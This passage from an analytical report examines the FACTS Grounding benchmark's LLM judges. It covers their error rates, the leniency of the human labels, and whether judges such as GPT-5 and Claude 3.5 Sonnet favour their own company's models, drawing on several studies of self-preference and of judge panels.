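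On this reading, GPT-4o caught only 29 of the 150 ineligible answers. Since all three judges must object, the full check could catch at most 19% of them. It could also wrongly disqualify at most 5% of eligible answers. This fits the stated aim of removing only the worst answers, but it leaves plenty of room for a model to gain points by being vague. Cheng and colleagues report no new validation of the eligibility check for version 2, although both models that carry it out are new.

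### How reliable are the human labels?

These error rates depend on the human labels being correct. A rater who reads a long answer and gives one verdict may miss a single unsupported claim or forgive it because the rest is sound. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, looked for this problem in four collections of summaries that people had labelled faithful or unfaithful to a source. Five language models judged every sentence, and the researchers then tested whether the human labels fitted the all-or-nothing rule or the average of the sentence verdicts.

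In two collections, the average matched the human labels better than the strict rule did for all five models. In the other two, it did so for three of the five. This comparison is indirect because a model's mistakes on single sentences affect the strict rule more than the average. Zhang and colleagues checked the models against their own sentence labels and concluded that the error rates were low enough for the comparison to be valid.

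The researchers also looked at summaries that people had labelled faithful but all five models objected to. These made up 2%, 7%, 14% and 40% of the "faithful" summaries in the four collections. The 40% is doubtful because that collection's text often split into fragments instead of full sentences. The researchers, without outside annotators, reread 78 of the sentences that all five models had flagged and found 61 of them unfaithful.

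Labelling each sentence separately helps only partly. In one dataset where people labelled every sentence, raters accepted one that cited Resolution 20-0386 instead of 21-0386, the number in the source.

If the raters for FACTS Grounding were lenient in the same way, some of the judges' false fails would be correct rejections. Suppose that 25 of the 252 "grounded" answers in the version 2 study contain an ungrounded claim, and that GPT-5 rejected all 25. Its false-fail rate would drop from 27% to 19%, and its false-pass rate from 32% to 24%. The real effect could be larger or smaller. Lenience does little to explain the false passes, though, because an answer that even a lenient rater calls ungrounded probably contains a real error. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted half of the answers that raters called ungrounded.

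Cheng and colleagues don't describe how their raters labelled the grounding answers. For the suite's image test, they had annotators mark contradictions sentence by sentence, and that test's judge reached a macro-F1 of 78.2.

### Newer judges on an easier task

Later models agree with people much more closely on some related tasks. *DocScope* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of question answering over long PDF documents and compares several possible judges with human annotators on three grading tasks. It also measures agreement among the annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

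| Grading task | Agreement between people (alpha) | Macro-F1 of the judges |
|---|---|---|
| Does the marked region of the page cover the evidence? | 0.53 | 69.7–83.9 |
| Does the response support a given fact? | 0.61 | 88.4–94.0 |
| Does the final answer match the reference answer? | 0.89 | 96.0–97.3 |

Fact-checking is the task closest to FACTS Grounding. On it, Qwen3.6-Plus had the highest macro-F1 at 94.0, followed by GPT-5.5 at 89.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 at 88.9. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was between 0.77 and 0.88 for the five models tested. The kappa calculated from the version 2 judges' results is only 0.31 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.32 for GPT-5.

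Most of that difference probably comes from the task. A DocScope judge checks whether a response contains a short fact written by a person. A FACTS Grounding judge has to check every claim in a long answer, and a mistake on any one of them can make the verdict wrong. Within DocScope, a newer model was not always a much better judge either. GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 by 14 points of macro-F1 on page regions but by only one point on facts.

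The DocScope judges did best on the task where people agreed most and worst on the task where people agreed least. It would therefore help to know how closely the human raters for FACTS Grounding agreed with each other, but neither Jacovi and colleagues nor Cheng and colleagues report this. Without that figure, nobody can tell how much of the judges' measured error comes from disagreement among the raters.

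## Whether judges favour models from their own company

Google designed FACTS Grounding, supplies one of its judges and took the top three places at launch. *Google's DeepMind Aims to Fix LLMs' Lying Ways*, an article on the technology site Hackster, said critics might wonder about those three places. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* (2025), an AI-written and lightly edited summary for journalists, raises the same objection to the December 2025 suite: "When the referee is also a competitor, healthy skepticism is warranted." It calls for replication by researchers with no ties to AI companies.

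As safeguards, Google uses judges from several companies, keeps half of the questions private and has Kaggle run the tests. Kaggle's role adds little independence because Google owns it. VentureBeat's *The 70% factuality ceiling* calls Kaggle Google's "data science unit". These safeguards don't cover the design of the test. Google decided what counts as grounded, and its models may do well partly because the company trains them with a similar definition in mind.

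The published scores can't settle that last point, but they can be used to check the judges for two kinds of bias. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to grade its own answers more favourably than their quality warrants. Family preference is the same tendency towards other models from the judge's company. Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental, which led at launch, was not a judge, so any favour it got from Gemini 1.5 Pro would be family preference.

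### Version 1 scores by judge

Jacovi and colleagues give the launch scores separately for each judge. This table averages the public and private halves for the top five models:

| Answering model | Judge: Gemini 1.5 Pro | Judge: GPT-4o | Judge: Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental | 87.9 | 77.3 | 85.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 87.7 | 78.6 | 82.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87.0 | 72.0 | 81.1 |
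| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.7 | 69.8 | 83.9 |
| GPT-4o | 85.9 | 72.8 | 77.7 |
| Average of all nine models | 81.8 | 66.4 | 76.3 |

OpenAI's GPT-4o ranked Gemini 1.5 Flash first and Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental second on both halves of the test, so Google's lead is not explained by favouritism from its own judge. That judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, ranked 2.0 Flash Experimental only fourth on the public half, behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

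The fairest way to compare two companies' models is to use the third company's judge. Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental leads Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 7.5 points with GPT-4o as judge, and leads GPT-4o by 7.9 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge. Those leads are only 4.2 and 4.8 points in the published averages.

Without Google's judge, the two Gemini Flash models would still come first and second, but Gemini 1.5 Pro would drop from third to fourth, about a quarter of a point behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

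The other judges show clearer signs of self-preference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave itself the highest score on the public half, 86.7% against 84.8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental, though only the third-highest on the private half. Jacovi and colleagues found that judges rated their own outputs 3.23% higher on average than those of other models, but don't explain how they calculated this figure or say whether it allows for real differences in quality.

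The scores by judge allow a rough estimate of how much each judge favours its own company's model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored its own answers 7.5 points above its average for the nine models. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o scored the same answers 2.9 and 3.3 points above their averages, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured its own answers by about 4.4 points more than the other judges did. The same calculation gives 3.6 points for GPT-4o and zero for Gemini 1.5 Pro, an average of 2.7 across the three judges. These estimates are imprecise, and Gemini 1.5 Pro accepts so many answers that its scores bunch together near the top, which could hide some bias. But they don't suggest that Google's judge was more biased than the others.

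Self-preference may have decided one place on the leaderboard. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished 0.6 points ahead of GPT-4o, although both judges from companies other than Anthropic gave GPT-4o the higher score.

Differences in strictness were much larger. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the nine models an average score 15 points higher than GPT-4o did. But a strict judge lowers every model's score, so strictness affects the level of the scores more than the order. Jacovi and colleagues also combined the six rankings (three judges, two halves) with the Condorcet method, which compares each pair of models only by which one ranks higher. This gave the same order as the average scores.

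Another concern is that Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental led Claude 3.5 Sonnet by only 1.0 point on the public half of the questions but by 7.3 on the private half. Google's lead over GPT-4o was nearly the same on both halves, at 4.7 and 4.9 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about five points lower on the private questions than on the public ones, and Claude 3.5 Haiku about seven points lower, while no other model's score changed by much more than two. Most of Sonnet's drop came from disqualified answers. Jacovi and colleagues don't discuss this difference between the halves, and outsiders can't investigate it without the private questions.

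### Version 2 has no Anthropic judge

The judges are now Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, so Google's and OpenAI's models have a judge from their own company, while Anthropic's and xAI's do not. Cheng and colleagues don't explain why they left Anthropic out. They tested 13 combinations of judge and prompt, of which nine used Gemini models, three used OpenAI models and one used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Claude combination had the second-lowest macro-F1, which was a good reason to drop that model. But the model dated from October 2024, and they didn't test any newer Claude models as judges, although they scored answers from four newer ones.

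If GPT-5 favours its own answers by 3.23 points, this would add about 1.6 points to its factuality score, since it is one of two judges. GPT-5 leads Claude 4.5 Opus by 7.5 points, so without that boost it would still be about 5.9 points ahead. GPT-5 would have to favour itself by 15 points to explain the whole gap.

This calculation assumes that the version 1 figure reflects a real bias, can be read as percentage points, and carries over to a new judge and a new prompt. It also assumes that Gemini 2.5 Flash treats OpenAI and Anthropic alike. Nobody outside Google can check these assumptions because Cheng and colleagues don't publish version 2 scores by judge, though doing so would be an easy improvement.

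Favouritism towards a judge's own company doesn't seem to determine the version 2 ranking. Four OpenAI models, including GPT-5.1 and o3, scored below every Claude model even though one of the judges was from OpenAI. Gemini 3 Pro, Google's newest model at the time, finished just behind GPT-5. A bias of a few points could still change the order where scores are close, as with Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9) and GPT-5 (69.6), which both graded their own answers.

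### Separating bias from quality

A judge may rate its own answers highly because they are good, so a study of bias needs evidence of their quality other than the judge's ratings. Three recent studies get this evidence in different ways.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings. Nine models answered 596 prompts, including 200 summarisation tasks, and then graded all 5,364 answers. Three trained people also rated each answer on six qualities, one of which was faithfulness to the input. The researchers then fitted a regression, which in simplified form is:

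judge's score = judge's general leniency + (sensitivity × human score) + self-preference + family preference

The self-preference term applies only when a judge grades its own answer, and the family term only when it grades another model from the same family. If a judge consistently scores its own answers higher than other answers with the same human score, the difference counts as self-preference.

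GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both judges in version 1 of FACTS Grounding, favoured their own answers. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured answers from other models in their own families, while the Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale where most average scores were between 0.90 and 1.0, but about as large as the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most models favoured their own answers less on summaries than on open-ended questions, which is reassuring for FACTS Grounding because summarising is closer to what it tests.

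This is the most relevant of the three studies, though it included no Gemini model. Its human ratings are also a noisy measure of quality. The raters' agreement was low by Krippendorff's alpha (0.28), although all three raters gave the same rating 81% of the time. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that quality differences the raters missed could inflate the estimates of bias.

In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the human ratings with the combined verdict of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. They had a judge choose between its own answer and another model's, then compared how often the judge and the three reference models chose the judge's answer. Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers 52.3% of the time, less often than the reference models did (54.5%). Without the reference, the 52.3% would have looked like slight favouritism.

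Large models were much less biased towards their own answers than small ones. When Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B each judged the pair's answers, the excess was 21.6 percentage points for the 8B model and 0.4 for the 70B model. The FACTS judges are much more capable than the small models in this study, which suggests that their self-preference is modest, though not necessarily zero. When the researchers swapped the order of the answers, Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its choice in more than 45% of cases. In the remaining cases, it preferred its own answers 96.6% of the time, compared with 88.0% for the reference models. The reference models matched human choices on only 74 of 100 test pairs.

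Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, looked only at family preference, using four families of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. One judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, for 9,312 judgments. All four judges saw the same answers, so differences in how much they favoured a family can't come from the quality of its answers. Yi's answers, for example, received 49.7% of the available support from the Yi judge but only 42.1% from the other three judges, a difference of 7.6 points.

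The preference for a judge's own family was 3.4 points for Llama, 7.6 each for Qwen and Yi, and 8.4 for Google's Gemma, with an average of 6.7. A simpler method, comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, would have made Qwen look very biased (16.0 points) and Yi unbiased (−0.4), mainly because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

Familiarity may be part of the cause. Judges found text from their own family easier to predict, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove familiarity causes the preference, since easily predicted text might also be better in ways a judge recognises.

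They also tested panels in which one judge came from the same family as one of the two answering models. These panels gave a different result from a panel balanced across the four families in 18.5% of comparisons. Version 2 has a similar imbalance whenever a Google or OpenAI model competes with a Claude or Grok model.

If GPT-5 favoured itself by 6.7 points, its lead over Claude 4.5 Opus would shrink from 7.5 to about 4.1, just outside the margin of error of roughly 3.9. If the bias were 8.4 points, as with Gemma, the lead would shrink to 3.3, which could be due to chance. These figures are pessimistic for FACTS Grounding, because the study's judges chose the better of two answers to general prompts, where style matters more than when a judge checks one answer against a document. Still, the lead in version 2 is comfortable only if the bias is small, and confirming that would require separate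 scores from each judge.

### Are several judges better than one?

A panel can offset favouritism if its judges favour different companies' models. Version 1 had one judge from each of the three companies whose models it tested, so the judges' biases at least partly cancelled out. Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend such mixed panels when no human ratings are available.

Panels are less useful against mistakes that the judges share. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges on about 1,000 items with known answers. If their errors had been independent, all nine should have been wrong on less than one item. They were all wrong on 51. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which gives the number of independent votes that the panel is worth:

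effective votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × correlation)

By this measure, nine judges are worth 2.2 independent votes. With the same correlation, the three judges in version 1 would be worth 1.7 and the two in version 2 would be worth 1.4. The true correlation for the FACTS judges is unknown because Google doesn't publish their verdicts on individual answers.

Google uses Gemini 2.5 Pro as the only judge in another FACTS test, which measures recall from memory. Cheng and colleagues chose a single judge after finding that a panel with o3 and Grok 4 gave the same rankings. But this judge only matches a short answer to a reference answer, which leaves less room for bias than judging a long answer does.

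Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested panels on a task much closer to FACTS Grounding in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. Several of the researchers worked at Vectara, which has its own hallucination leaderboard. Their method, FaithJudge, gives a judge other models' answers based on the same source, in which people have marked the hallucinations, and then has the judge grade a new answer. In the main experiment, the judge saw nine annotated summaries of an article and then graded a tenth summary.

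The strongest single judge, OpenAI's o3-mini with high reasoning effort, had a balanced accuracy of 84.0%. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of faithful and unfaithful answers that a judge classifies correctly.) A majority vote of GPT-4o and two open-weight models reached 80.7%, and adding o3-mini to that panel didn't help. A second experiment was kinder to panels:

| Answers graded | o3-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick | Majority vote |
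|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of businesses from data | 85.1 | 84.0 | 80.6 | 85.8 |
| Answers to questions | 85.4 | 84.2 | 81.2 | 83.8 |
| Summaries (RAGTruth dataset) | 84.9 | 82.7 | 83.7 | 88.0 |
| Summaries (FaithBench dataset) | 77.6 | 75.5 | 76.9 | 79.1 |

The vote beat every individual judge on three of the four sets, by 0.7 to 3.1 points, but on only two when measured by macro-F1. Panels therefore seem to help most when their members are about equally good, and a weak member can cancel the benefit. This is a reason to leave Claude 3.5 Sonnet out of version 2, but not untested newer Claude models.

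Human-annotated examples made a bigger difference. With o3-mini as the judge, FaithJudge's balanced accuracy was 4 to 12 points higher than the FACTS Grounding prompt's on the same four sets. But nine annotated answers for each of the 1,719 FACTS questions would take more than 15,000 human annotations, whereas Google used 320 labelled answers to choose the version 2 judges.

Tamber and colleagues also checked for self-preference, and none of their three judges ranked itself first. o3-mini flagged hallucinations in 64 of its own answers and 52 of Gemini 2.0 Flash's. Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged 31 of its own and 29 of o3-mini's. Llama 4 Maverick ranked itself last. As in version 1 of FACTS Grounding, the judges differed more in strictness than in self-preference. Llama 4 Maverick flagged about twice as many answers overall as Gemini 2.0 Flash.

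The FaithJudge leaderboard is also some of the best outside evidence on Google's lead, because Google had no part in designing it and its only judge is o3-mini, an OpenAI model. Among the 12 models in the published ranking, an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with hallucinations in 7.6% of its answers, and Gemini 2.0 Flash came second with 10.2%. o3-mini itself had 12.5%, GPT-4o 15.9% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 16.1%. Bias towards the judge's own company cannot explain why Google's models came top, though the test is not a full replication of FACTS Grounding because its source texts are mostly short.
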